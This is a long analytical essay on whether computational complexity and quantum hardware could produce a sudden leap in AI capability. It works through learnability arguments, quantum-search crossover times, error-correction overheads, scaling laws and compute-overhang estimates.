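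Van Rooij and colleagues have a possible answer, since they describe human intelligence as general enough to apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems. If human behaviour contained almost every pattern that a computer can produce, D would be nearly as varied as the proof requires. Guerzhoy replies that somebody would have to prove this, and that human behaviour looks highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules of chess.

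Another possible repair relies on the fact that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper. But if the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a coded message, learning is certain to fail, but an AI wouldn't need to predict the message to be human-like, since people without the key can't do it either.

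Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable, but notes that a proof that it isn't would have to account for a method's inductive bias, meaning the kinds of pattern it finds most easily. Image-recognition networks, for example, are designed to suit natural images. A search without such a bias might be hopeless where a suitable network succeeds.

#### The limit on program length

The limit k usually gets too little attention. In the "chance" case, the definition excludes only good programs of length at most k, so a longer one might still work, just as extra hidden units solved the team problem. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes Hirahara and Nanashima's result that, if NP problems were easy on average, a learner could efficiently find rules nearly as accurate as the best in a given class, for data that an efficient process can generate. P might still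 differ from NP, because the worst cases could remain hard. In that situation the theorem about Dr. Ingenia would be true, but she could succeed by allowing a longer program.

Most cryptographers think that NP problems are hard on average, because secure encryption requires it. If so, some functions are unlearnable at any program length, but that conclusion comes from cryptography and shows nothing specific about human behaviour.

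NP-hardness also does not justify the word "astronomical", because it rules out polynomial-time methods at most. ETH used to justify it. SH could replace ETH, but the resulting bound would depend on how much each translation in the proof enlarges the problem.

An AI that designs better chips or algorithms could speed up its own development even if it behaved nothing like a person, so human-likeness is the wrong test for claims about faster hardware.

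### Hard problems that computers solve anyway

Even a proven exponential limit can matter little for a particular task, such as playing chess. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play on boards of unlimited size takes exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. But real boards have 64 squares, and a program can beat every human without playing perfectly. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites chess and Go to argue against the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who had claimed that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people.

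The travelling-salesman problem with 85,900 cities is a stronger example, because the solution is exact. The problem came from the manufacture of computer chips, and David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and others solved it in 2006. A classic method with a guaranteed running time would need so many steps that the number has about 26,000 digits. Their program first allowed fractions of a link between cities, which makes the problem easy but gives a total length that is too short. It then added conditions that every real tour satisfies and the fractional solution violated, and split the problem into cases where necessary. Adding a condition could raise the minimum length but never lower it. When that minimum reached the length of a tour they already had, they knew that no shorter tour existed.

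Modern satisfiability solvers also learn from failed attempts. Suppose that if A is true, then B must be true and C must be false, but if B is true, then C must be true. A solver that sets A to true soon reaches a contradiction. It then records that A must be false and never tries A as true again, whatever values the other variables take. In a formula with a hundred other variables, this rules out 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

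Industrial formulas contain many short chains of reasoning, which is why solvers can handle some with millions of variables. The same solvers can get stuck on patternless random formulas with fewer than a thousand variables. Typical difficulty therefore has to be judged on problems typical of the work in question. A developer who wants to know whether a planning task is feasible learns more from running a solver on past examples of the task than from the NP-completeness of planning or the solver's results on random formulas.

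Mathematical proof is a less clear case because nobody can say in advance which conjectures have short proofs. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-complete. In 2026 AI systems nevertheless found proofs that specialists had failed to find for decades. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Later that month it published a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves concentrate. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

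A list of published proofs omits failed searches, so it isn't enough to calculate a success rate. The published proofs were also presumably easier to find than proofs of conjectures that remain open. But the list does show that many important mathematical problems are not worst cases for the methods AI now uses.

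## From fewer steps to less time: error correction and clock speed

A quantum search of 10¹² items takes about 785,000 rounds of Grover's algorithm, while an ordinary search takes up to 10¹² trials. Suppose each round takes 10 milliseconds and an ordinary processor makes a billion trials a second. The quantum computer then needs about 2.2 hours, while the processor can search the whole list in about 17 minutes. The quantum search takes almost eight times as long, even though it needs about 1.3 million times fewer steps.

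The quantum computer does better on longer searches because its number of rounds grows only as the square root of N. At these speeds the crossover point is near 6 × 10¹³ items, a search that takes either machine about 17 hours. But the classical search can be split among many processors. With 10,000 processors, the crossover point moves to about 6 × 10²¹ items, a search that takes either side about 20 years.

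For any quadratic speedup of this kind,

crossover time ≈ 0.62 × (time per round)² × (ordinary trials per second).

If each round took a tenth of the time, the quantum computer would reach the crossover after a hundredth of the running time. Past the crossover, its lead over the single processor grows only in proportion to how long it runs. To be a million times faster, it would have to run a search lasting a million times 17 hours, or nearly 2,000 years. These estimates therefore depend heavily on whether 10 milliseconds per round is realistic.

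### Many physical qubits for one logical qubit

The best superconducting processors make an error in about one of every thousand two-qubit gates, according to physicist John Preskill's December 2025 talk on Quantum Frontiers. The search above needs tens of millions of gates, so without error correction it would fail almost at once.

Ordinary computers can protect a bit by repeating it. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* describes the simplest scheme, in which 0 becomes 000, 1 becomes 111, and a majority vote repairs a single flipped bit. A quantum computer can't do this directly, because it can't copy an unknown quantum state, and reading the qubits would destroy the superposition. SciTechDaily's *Physicists Perform "Quantum Surgery" To Fix Errors While Computing* (2026) explains that qubits also suffer phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude and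 have no counterpart in ordinary bits.

The solution is to measure whether qubits agree without measuring their values. For example, three qubits can be in a superposition of 000 and 111. One check compares the first with the second, and another compares the second with the third. If an error flips the middle qubit, the state becomes a superposition of 010 and 101. Both checks then find a mismatch, which shows that the middle qubit needs to be flipped back. Since 010 and 101 give the same results, the checks reveal nothing about the amplitudes. A full code adds other checks for phase flips. The checks can also go wrong, so the machine repeats them throughout the calculation, and a program called a decoder infers the most likely errors from the results.

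The most widely studied design, the surface code, does all this on a flat grid where each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. Its code distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without any check noticing. A logical qubit of distance d takes about 2d² physical qubits, or 1,800 for a distance of 30. *Need One Bell-pair Only (NOBOL) for Low-Overhead Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the logical error rate in each round of checks:

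C × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is a threshold that depends on the code, and C is a constant. If p is a tenth of the threshold, raising the distance by two divides the logical error rate by ten. If p is above the threshold, a larger code raises the logical error rate, because the extra qubits introduce more errors than the checks remove.

### The expensive gates

Error correction makes some gates need far more resources than others. The Clifford gates, which include the Hadamard gate, need fairly few. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that contains only Clifford gates, so a useful quantum algorithm needs at least one other kind. The usual choice for logic is the Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit if the first two are both 1. It is a reversible AND, and testing a candidate solution consists largely of ANDs.

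The surface code has no practical way to apply a Toffoli gate directly, so the machine has to prepare a special "magic state" on other qubits and use it up to perform the gate. Fresh magic states are too noisy, so a part of the machine called a factory distils many of them into a few good ones. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* that one Toffoli gate takes 5.5 × d rounds of checks. With a distance d of 30 and one microsecond per round, that is about 170 microseconds. A conventional chip performs the equivalent operation with a few transistors in well under a nanosecond.

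The factory also takes up a lot of space. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) use an estimate of 147,904 physical qubits for one factory, which would be enough space for 77 logical qubits.

At 170 microseconds a gate, the assumed 10 milliseconds per round allows only 59 Toffoli gates. Babbush and colleagues treat 100 as a bare minimum for an interesting problem, so the table shows the same search with 100 gates per round at several published speeds. The figure for ion traps, which hold charged atoms in electric fields, also comes from Babbush and colleagues. Hoefler and colleagues assumed 10 microseconds, which is optimistic for a machine of the coming decades. The figure for neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place, combines Preskill's estimate of about a millisecond per round of checks with the 165 rounds of the surface code.

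| Toffoli gate time | Quantum search of 10¹² items | Crossover with one processor | Crossover with 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds (optimistic future machine) | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 71 days |
| 170 microseconds (superconducting) | 3.7 hours | 2 days | 56 years |
| 17 milliseconds (ion trap) | 15 days | 56 years | 565,000 years |
| 165 milliseconds (neutral atoms) | 150 days | 5,300 years | 53 million years |

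The last row is too pessimistic, because atoms can move during a calculation, which allows gates that need far fewer rounds of error checks. But even with ten rounds per gate, the crossover with a single processor would take about 20 years.

Assuming a hundred gates also favors every machine in the table. A 3-SAT problem with 40 variables has about 10¹² assignments, and a hard one has around 170 conditions. Testing all the conditions in a straightforward way takes about 1,000 Toffoli gates. With that many gates, the superconducting machine's crossover with one processor moves from two days to about seven months.

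### Crossover times for quadratic, cubic and quartic speedups

Babbush and colleagues asked how the picture changes for speedups larger than quadratic. In their model the quantum computer calls some subroutine M times and the ordinary computer calls its own version Mᵏ times, so k is 2 for a quadratic speedup, 3 for a cubic one and 4 for a quartic one. If one call takes t_Q on the quantum machine and t_C on the ordinary one, the two draw level after

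t_Q × (t_Q/t_C)^(1/(k−1)).

Their most detailed example is simulated annealing, a method that improves a candidate solution through small random changes. For a standard test problem with 512 variables, one quantum step needs about 2,600 Toffoli gates and takes 440 milliseconds. An ordinary processor core does the same job in 7 nanoseconds, about 63 million times faster. The table gives the crossover times against one core and many cores that share the work perfectly.

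| Speedup | One core | 1,000 cores | 1,000,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

Only the quadratic row describes a known algorithm for this task. Known quartic speedups are rare, though Matthew Hastings's method for finding a faint pattern in a large array of noisy numbers is one. In an easier example with only 100 Toffoli gates per call, a quantum computer with a quadratic speedup overtakes one ordinary core after 2.4 hours, but takes a year to overtake 3,000 cores. Babbush and colleagues point out that the quantum computer would probably need thousands of ordinary cores just to run its decoder.

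Hoefler and colleagues set a limit of about two weeks and asked how much arithmetic each call could contain if a quantum computer was to outperform a classical chip within that time. Their hypothetical quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, performs gates on all of them at once every 10 microseconds, and can link any two directly. No known error-correction scheme allows both simultaneous gates on all qubits and direct links between any two without a large slowdown. They compared this machine with a single chip of the size and technology of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020.

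| Speedup | 16-bit multiplications per call | 32-bit integer multiplications per call | Simple logical operations per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.2 | 0.003 | 68 |
| Cubic | 45,800 | 1,630 | 12.5 million |
| Quartic | 2.8 million | 130,000 | 712 million |

With a quadratic speedup, a call can't contain even one multiplication. One 16-bit multiplication per call would delay the crossover to about two months, and one 32-bit multiplication to about ten years.

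These figures count strongly against proposals that put a neural network inside a quantum search. A language model with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications for each token. At 10,500 multiplications a second, the hypothetical quantum machine would take about 26 hours to produce one token, while the A100 takes about five microseconds at its peak speed. If a quantum search used such a model to judge each candidate, with one token per judgement, it would have to run for about 160 million years to become faster than the A100 with a quadratic speedup, or about 11 years with a quartic one.

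Data transfer also limits the quantum computer. Even if every qubit takes in one bit with each gate, the machine reads a billion bits a second, a ten-thousandth of the A100's rate. It would take 3.7 days to read a 40-terabyte training set once, while the A100 would take 32 seconds. Hoefler and colleagues conclude that quantum computers will suit problems that require a lot of computation on very little data.

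Both analyses assume that the ordinary computer can split its work into many parallel parts. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that the conventional chip would run about 100,000 times slower if every operation had to wait for the one before. A quantum algorithm with a quadratic speedup could then use several thousand multiplications per call and still be faster. They call this case extremely unrealistic, and it certainly doesn't describe neural networks. Their multiplications can run in parallel, which is why graphics chips became the standard hardware for AI.

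### What later estimates have revised

Later estimates have lowered some of the resource requirements without overturning the conclusion. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021) applied a quadratic speedup to pricing financial risk, using a more efficient circuit. The result was less pessimistic than Babbush and colleagues', but an advantage on a modest machine still looked unlikely. According to *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American workshop, quantum technology is unlikely ever to perform elementary operations faster than conventional chips, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer of them.

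Estimates of the hardware needed for factoring have fallen sharply. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, assuming the same error rate of one in a thousand. According to Preskill, most of the reduction came from three changes: approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, denser storage for idle logical qubits, and a more efficient way to make magic states.

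The approximate arithmetic also makes the calculation a few times longer. That is well worth accepting for factoring, because the best known alternative would need trillions of years. It would not be worth accepting for a quadratic speedup, since a machine with rounds three times slower takes nine times as long to reach the crossover. The fall from 20 million qubits to one million is a good reason to replace old encryption sooner, but it is weak evidence of how fast a quantum computer could run AI.

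### Quantum machines in late 2026

In October 2026, Quantinuum stored a logical qubit on Helios, its ion-trap machine, with about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checks. Google's superconducting Willow chip had recorded 772 per million in comparable tests, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reported that each increase in the logical qubit's size, from 7 physical qubits to 19 and then to 37, cut errors about twelvefold.

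Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. The arithmetic works if each further step still cuts the error rate by a factor of twelve. Six more steps would then bring it to about 1.7 in a trillion, with 271 physical qubits per logical qubit, or about 27,000 in all. The search of 10¹² items needs roughly this reliability because its 79 million Toffoli gates, at 165 rounds of checks each, give 100 logical qubits about a trillion chances to fail.

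The record is for memory, however. A simple operation between two logical qubits went wrong about seven times in 100,000, and Helios has only 98 physical qubits. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (2026), which reports the record, states that it remains to be shown that magic states, which the resource-intensive gates consume, also improve as the code grows. In early December, NEWSru.co.il reported that Quantinuum had detected and corrected errors in real time during a calculation, which is a necessary step beyond storage.

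Superconducting machines are much faster but less accurate. A team from IBM and the University of Chicago ran 2,415 two-qubit gates and 468 T gates, a simpler relative of the Toffoli gate, on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes, according to Rambler's *Квантовый компьютер за 15 минут провел расчеты, которые не под силу обычному*. They used error detection, which spots faulty runs without repairing them. This method becomes impractical for long calculations because almost every run contains an error. The team's 468 T gates are also far fewer than 79 million Toffolis would need, since each Toffoli requires several T gates.

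Neutral-atom machines have the most qubits and the slowest error checks. In November 2025, a Harvard-led group combined the main ingredients of error correction in one system of 448 atoms, according to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025). Lead author Dolev Bluvstein still saw many technical challenges in reaching millions of qubits. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) gives a target of 10⁹ to 10¹² operations for broad practical use.

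Company roadmaps point to the end of the decade. Quantinuum (2026) expects its error-corrected machine Apollo by 2029. IBM plans to release Starling the same year and a larger machine, Blue Jay, in 2033, according to Herald Business' *The wires, not the qubits, were holding quantum computers back*. Dan Olds of The Register, whose analysis Elbalad News summarised in November, thinks quantum computers are at least five years from doing useful work better than today's supercomputers. Romanyuk, who made the million-fold claim in December, told Взгляд that the usual forecast is three to five years and that AI will shorten it. That may be right, given what AI did for algorithms this year, but building and cooling the hardware will still take time.

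### Errors that correction did not remove

On 13 November 2026, Взгляд referred to a report from earlier that week that physicists had found irremovable errors in quantum error correction, which cast doubt on practical use. By December, the newspaper was writing of "unforeseen difficulties". It did not name the experiment, the machine or the kind of error in either sentence, so neither is evidence of a limit on what error correction can do.

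The worry behind the report is still reasonable. Theorists had shown by 1996 that a noisy quantum computer can efficiently simulate a perfect one, but only if the noise is neither too strong nor too strongly correlated. The formula for the logical error rate also depends on errors being roughly independent. Several results from 2026 show what happens when errors are correlated or when another part of the system falls short.

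In May, Google researchers described bursts of phase errors that hit many qubits on a superconducting chip at once. According to Live in the Future, a hardware change meant to protect such chips from radiation did not stop the bursts. Such disturbances can last about a millisecond, long enough to spoil a thousand rounds of error checks.

Other faults have proved repairable. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes a test that exposes errors recurring at the same place over many rounds, which the usual memory experiments can miss. The experimenters found such errors and changed the circuit. With the new circuit, the logical error rate after 60 rounds was at most 3.2 in 100 million, about a hundred times lower than with the standard one.

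The problem can also be in the decoder. Simulations in *Correlated decoding loses the surface code's effective distance below threshold* (2026) showed that some advanced decoders fail on combinations of errors the code should be able to correct, while a simpler decoder handles far more of them. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports that a few bad qubits on IBM's Phoenix processor severely limited the benefit of a larger code, even though the average qubit was good enough. Better software or better manufacturing could fix either problem. The bursts on Google's chip are the most serious of these cases, because a larger code does not automatically help when many of its qubits fail at once.

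### How much faster the hardware would have to be

Optimists about quantum computing can point to several years of good progress. The computer scientist Dorit Aharonov told *Nature* in February that the timeline had become much shorter than people thought, in an article excerpted on Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026). The case for faster machines rests on better error-correcting codes, gates that need fewer resources, and more magic-state factories.

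Better codes mainly save qubits. Olds estimates that the surface code needs 500 to 2,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, while some qLDPC codes, a newer family, need 10 to 50. The qLDPC codes require long-range connections and more complicated control, so existing machines can't simply switch to them. Using fewer physical qubits per logical qubit doesn't make a gate faster, although the saved qubits could be used for extra factories.

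Reducing the resources each gate needs helps more directly. Magic-state cultivation, for example, grows one good state inside an expanding code and starts again whenever a check fails. *The limits of magic-state cultivation* (2026) proves that, to produce a state able to withstand a given number of faults, the method must keep discarding failed attempts until the code's distance is nearly twice what that number would suggest.

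Running factories in parallel is the most obvious way to gain speed. For the superconducting machine to match 10,000 ordinary processors within a day, each Grover round must take about 0.12 milliseconds, 1/144 of the 17 milliseconds in the table. That would require 144 factories of the older type and about 21 million physical qubits. Babbush and colleagues expect extra factories to speed up the gates by at most ten to a hundred times, so a developer would need some other improvement as well.

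For the quantum computer to be a million times faster than one processor in a search that lasts a day, each round of the search has to take about 12 microseconds, about 1,400 times faster than the published figure. If a round has 100 gates run one after another, each gate gets about a tenth of a microsecond, but a single round of error checks takes a full microsecond. Most of the gates would therefore have to run in parallel. In the annealing example, Babbush and colleagues found that gates a thousand times faster would reduce the crossover time against 1,000 cores from 880 years to under eight hours. They thought gates that fast would probably require a significant breakthrough.

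A better algorithm could change the outcome without better gates. With a quartic speedup, the same slow machine would overtake a million cores in five hours. With an exponential speedup, the rival machine's running time grows so quickly that it soon outweighs any constant factor, even one of ten billion. Hoefler and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look for speedups larger than quadratic, ideally exponential.

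## What a jump in computing speed would add to AI capability

Even if engineers solve the hardware problems and some part of AI runs a thousand or a million times faster, AI won't become more capable by the same factor. The gain depends on how much of the work gets faster and on what developers can do with the extra computing power.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the slow part of a job limits the speedup of the whole. If a fraction p of the running time becomes s times faster, the whole job runs

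1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose quantum hardware speeds up 30 per cent of an AI system's work. In a ten-hour job, seven hours stay as they were. Even if the other three shrink to nothing, the system runs only 1.43 times faster. A tenfold speedup of the same three hours already gives 1.37, so it hardly matters whether the quantum part is ten times faster or a million times.

Hardware can make a whole job 1,000 times faster only if it speeds up at least 99.9 per cent of the work. Known quantum algorithms help with few AI workloads, and not with most of the matrix arithmetic, so 30 per cent is a generous estimate of the share they could speed up.

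Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but it may change. If the three hours are spent on search and search becomes 1,000 times faster, the developer can finish the same search in 11 seconds or search 1,000 times as much in three hours. Searching more may give better answers, though how much better depends on the problem. In a game with ten possible moves at each turn, exhaustive search would reach three moves further ahead.

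### Converting a speedup into years

The most favourable case is a general speedup, in which every part of the work runs faster. Developers already increase their computing power very quickly, so a sudden jump is equivalent to a certain number of years of ordinary growth:

years = ln(speedup) / ln(yearly growth factor)

*Trends in AI* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A 1,000-fold jump equals 4.3 years of growth at that rate, or 4.6 years at 4.5 times a year, a rate in the middle of an earlier estimate.

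The relevant growth rate depends on the question. The world's total stock of AI computing power affects how many copies of a model can run. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that this stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the relevant measure is chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 1.49-fold a year.

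| General speedup | Frontier training (5× a year) | World AI capacity (3.3× a year) | Chip performance per dollar (1.49× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 2.7 months | 3.6 months | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| 1,000,000 | 8.6 years | 11.6 years | 35 years |

The last column shows the longest times because the other two include rising spending. Gains from better hardware would add to gains from that spending, so a developer who got the hardware and kept increasing its spending would stay years ahead of the old trend.

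A jump is worth more years if ordinary growth slows, and there are reasons to expect it to. Part of the fivefold annual growth comes from longer training runs, whose duration has risen about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make no economic sense and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and a 1,000-fold jump would be worth 5.4 years. The leading laboratories' computing power has also grown faster than the world's supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it, which Epoch AI notes can't continue indefinitely.

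Delays in installing the new machines would reduce their advantage. A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. If the machines took that long to install, ordinary growth would meanwhile have multiplied training compute by about 29, so a 1,000-fold advantage over the chips available at the start would have shrunk to about 34-fold.

### What 1,000 times more compute does to prediction error

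A language model's prediction error, called the loss, measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 per cent. Developers describe how the loss falls with a scaling law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives in its basic form as

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

C is the amount of training compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss can't go below however much compute is used, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The floor exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name a novelist will choose for a character.

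The exponent α is small. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) measured it at about 0.03 at large scale, using a fit without a floor. At that value, 1,000 times more compute lowers the loss by about 19 per cent. The exponent for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was 0.048, which gives a reduction of 28 per cent. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put the floor at 1.69. With its constants, 1,000 times more compute would lower a model's loss from 2.0 to about 1.8, a reduction of only 10 per cent. The three figures differ partly because the studies used different data and ranges of compute.

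Such laws can hold over a large jump. The Marin project, which trains models in the open, forecast the final loss of a run of 10²³ arithmetic operations before carrying it out. The forecast was within 0.2 per cent and used 300 times less compute than the run, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes Marin's suite, which has 81 small runs for fitting the law and seven larger ones for checking it. This is good evidence for extrapolating a few hundredfold with the same training recipe, but much weaker evidence for extrapolating a millionfold.

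### Why a small change in error can be a large change in ability

These returns look poor beside the rapid progress of AI since 2020, a contrast that gives Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) its title. Part of the explanation is that no model can reduce the loss below the floor. In the Chinchilla example, the 10 per cent fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.8 reduces the gap above the floor from 0.31 to 0.11, which removes almost two thirds of the error that any model could remove.

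The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unpredictable. A model that learns to get the decisive step of a calculation right may lower its average loss very little. Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time finishes about 5 per cent of such tasks. At 99 per cent per step, it finishes about 37 per cent.

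Test scores can therefore stay flat while models improve, then rise quickly. In Marin's suite, scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even though the models give smoothly increasing probabilities to correct answers. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most models barely beat guessing below 10²⁴ operations. Above that, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase would add about 36 points, enough to raise a score from 40 to 76 per cent. The comparison covers models from different developers and dates, so better methods probably account for some of the rise.

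The gain also depends on where a model starts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) uses results from thousands of models to estimate the best score developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. As compute grows, the scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening, so the same 1,000-fold jump can add a lot to one skill and almost nothing to another. The curves for four of the six tests barely moved as new models came out. The curve for hard mathematics kept rising because better training produced higher scores from the same compute.

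#### One scale for different tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Within families of models trained with the same method, capability rises by about 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which compute increases. A 1,000-fold increase in compute therefore adds about 1.16 units, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

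The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so 1.16 units is about two years of progress. That is half the 4.3 years in the table, because developers also improve their algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year even if compute did not grow. A million-fold jump would be worth about four years of progress on this scale. These estimates are rough because the slope of 0.168 comes from three families of Llama models, whose slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20, and because nobody has measured it for a jump of this size from today's best models.

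Gains are easier to picture as longer tasks than as higher scores. The research group METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for software tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated that the horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.454 if the algorithms stay the same. With 1,000 times more compute, the horizon could be about 23 times longer, which would extend a horizon of one working day to about a working month. Ho and colleagues use a conversion that gives about 70 times instead of 23.

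The lower figure could still be too high. It rests on two model families, and the curve seems to flatten at the top. Whitfill and colleagues think the curve flattens partly because the larger Llama models weren't trained on more text, but some flattening remained after they corrected for this. Researchers also disagree about how to calculate horizons, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises METR's plot after fitting new statistical models to the same data.

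A developer could also spend the compute on experiments that lead to better algorithms. If staff did not increase, 1,000 times more compute would eventually produce a gain of about 60-fold, based on the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for research at OpenAI. This part of the gain would take time, because researchers would need to run the experiments and learn from them.

### What developers could do with the speed

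The figures above are for larger training runs. A developer could instead run more copies of a model, make each copy think faster, or let the model try more possible answers. Each use leaves less computing power for the others, and each has a different limit.

**Larger training runs** need more data. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate, so 1,000 times more compute requires about 32 times more text. A developer with 10¹³ tokens would need about 3 × 10¹⁴. Web text isn't growing nearly that fast. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) studied what a developer can do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. With the usual methods, repeating the text or enlarging the model eventually makes the model memorise the examples and predict new text worse. A penalty on large weights, about 30 times stronger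 than usual, prevented this. The loss then kept falling as the model grew, but towards a floor set by the amount of text. Developers can also use compute to produce new data, most easily in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

**More copies** need more memory as well as more arithmetic, because each copy of an AI agent working on a long task has to keep its own context (the text and results so far) available. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run such agents grew 4.6-fold, while their peak arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that the estimate assumes a context of 262,000 tokens and about 1,000 new tokens per request. In that calculation, Nvidia's GB300 chip does the work of eight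 older H200s, a much larger gain than its arithmetic speed suggests, partly because of better memory and faster links between chips. In a test with a real model, the GB300 reached about half the calculated rate. Conversely, a chip with 1,000 times the arithmetic speed but the same memory would run far fewer than 1,000 times as many agents.

**Faster thinking** is what Bostrom meant by weak superintelligence. Its main limit inside the computer is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. An ordinary language model has to read all its weights to produce each token. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 8 terabytes a second, a single reply can't come faster than about 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Splitting the model across many chips raises the limit until communication between them becomes the bottleneck. Models that use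 only some of their weights for each token are also faster.

Amdahl's law applies again to work outside the computer. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on thinking and programming and 40 on a laboratory experiment. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the project in just over 40 days, about 2.5 times as fast. It may do better by planning a more informative experiment, or by replacing the experiment with a simulation where one is accurate enough. Purely mathematical work would speed up far more because it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

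**More search at answer time** means trying many answers and keeping the best. If a prover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, 1,000 independent attempts give it a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one proof. This works well when a program can recognise a correct answer. For a business plan or a scientific theory, someone still has to judge the candidates, and having 1,000 of them may only add to that work. Search also can't find an answer that the model has practically no chance of producing.

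### Compute overhang without new ideas

Sevilla and Moreno argued in 2019 that quantum computing may create a compute overhang but no significant "insight overhang", meaning a stock of new ideas about AI. They said researchers usually define a problem precisely, then solve it in theory, then write an inefficient program and finally a practical one. Quantum algorithms had helped with the later stages. Shor's algorithm, for example, is a fast method for a problem that mathematicians had defined long before. Sevilla and Moreno therefore expected quantum computers to speed up existing AI methods.

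Most later work fits this prediction. Quantum backtracking and quantum transformers both start from their ordinary versions. Decoded quantum interferometry fits less well, since it turns optimisation into error correction instead of speeding up a standard optimisation program. The 2026 method of Zhao and colleagues for classifying data saves memory, an advantage we miss if we think of quantum computers only as accelerators. Tang's algorithms are more unusual, because a quantum idea led to a better method for ordinary computers. None of this has produced a new kind of AI, so I think the claim about insight has held up well.

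The claim about overhang is weaker. The AI boom drew on a real overhang. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. AI training methods suited the chips, and the text to train on was already online. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the supply of AI computing power has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Emberson's growth rate implies closer to 200-fold, but either figure means that a very large surplus was put to use within a few years.

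No existing factory could produce millions of logical qubits, and programmers would have to rewrite AI software for quantum computers. An overhang, meaning a sudden surplus of usable computing power, is plausible for simulating molecules, because good quantum algorithms for that already exist. For language models, a surplus is much more likely to come from a better ordinary chip.

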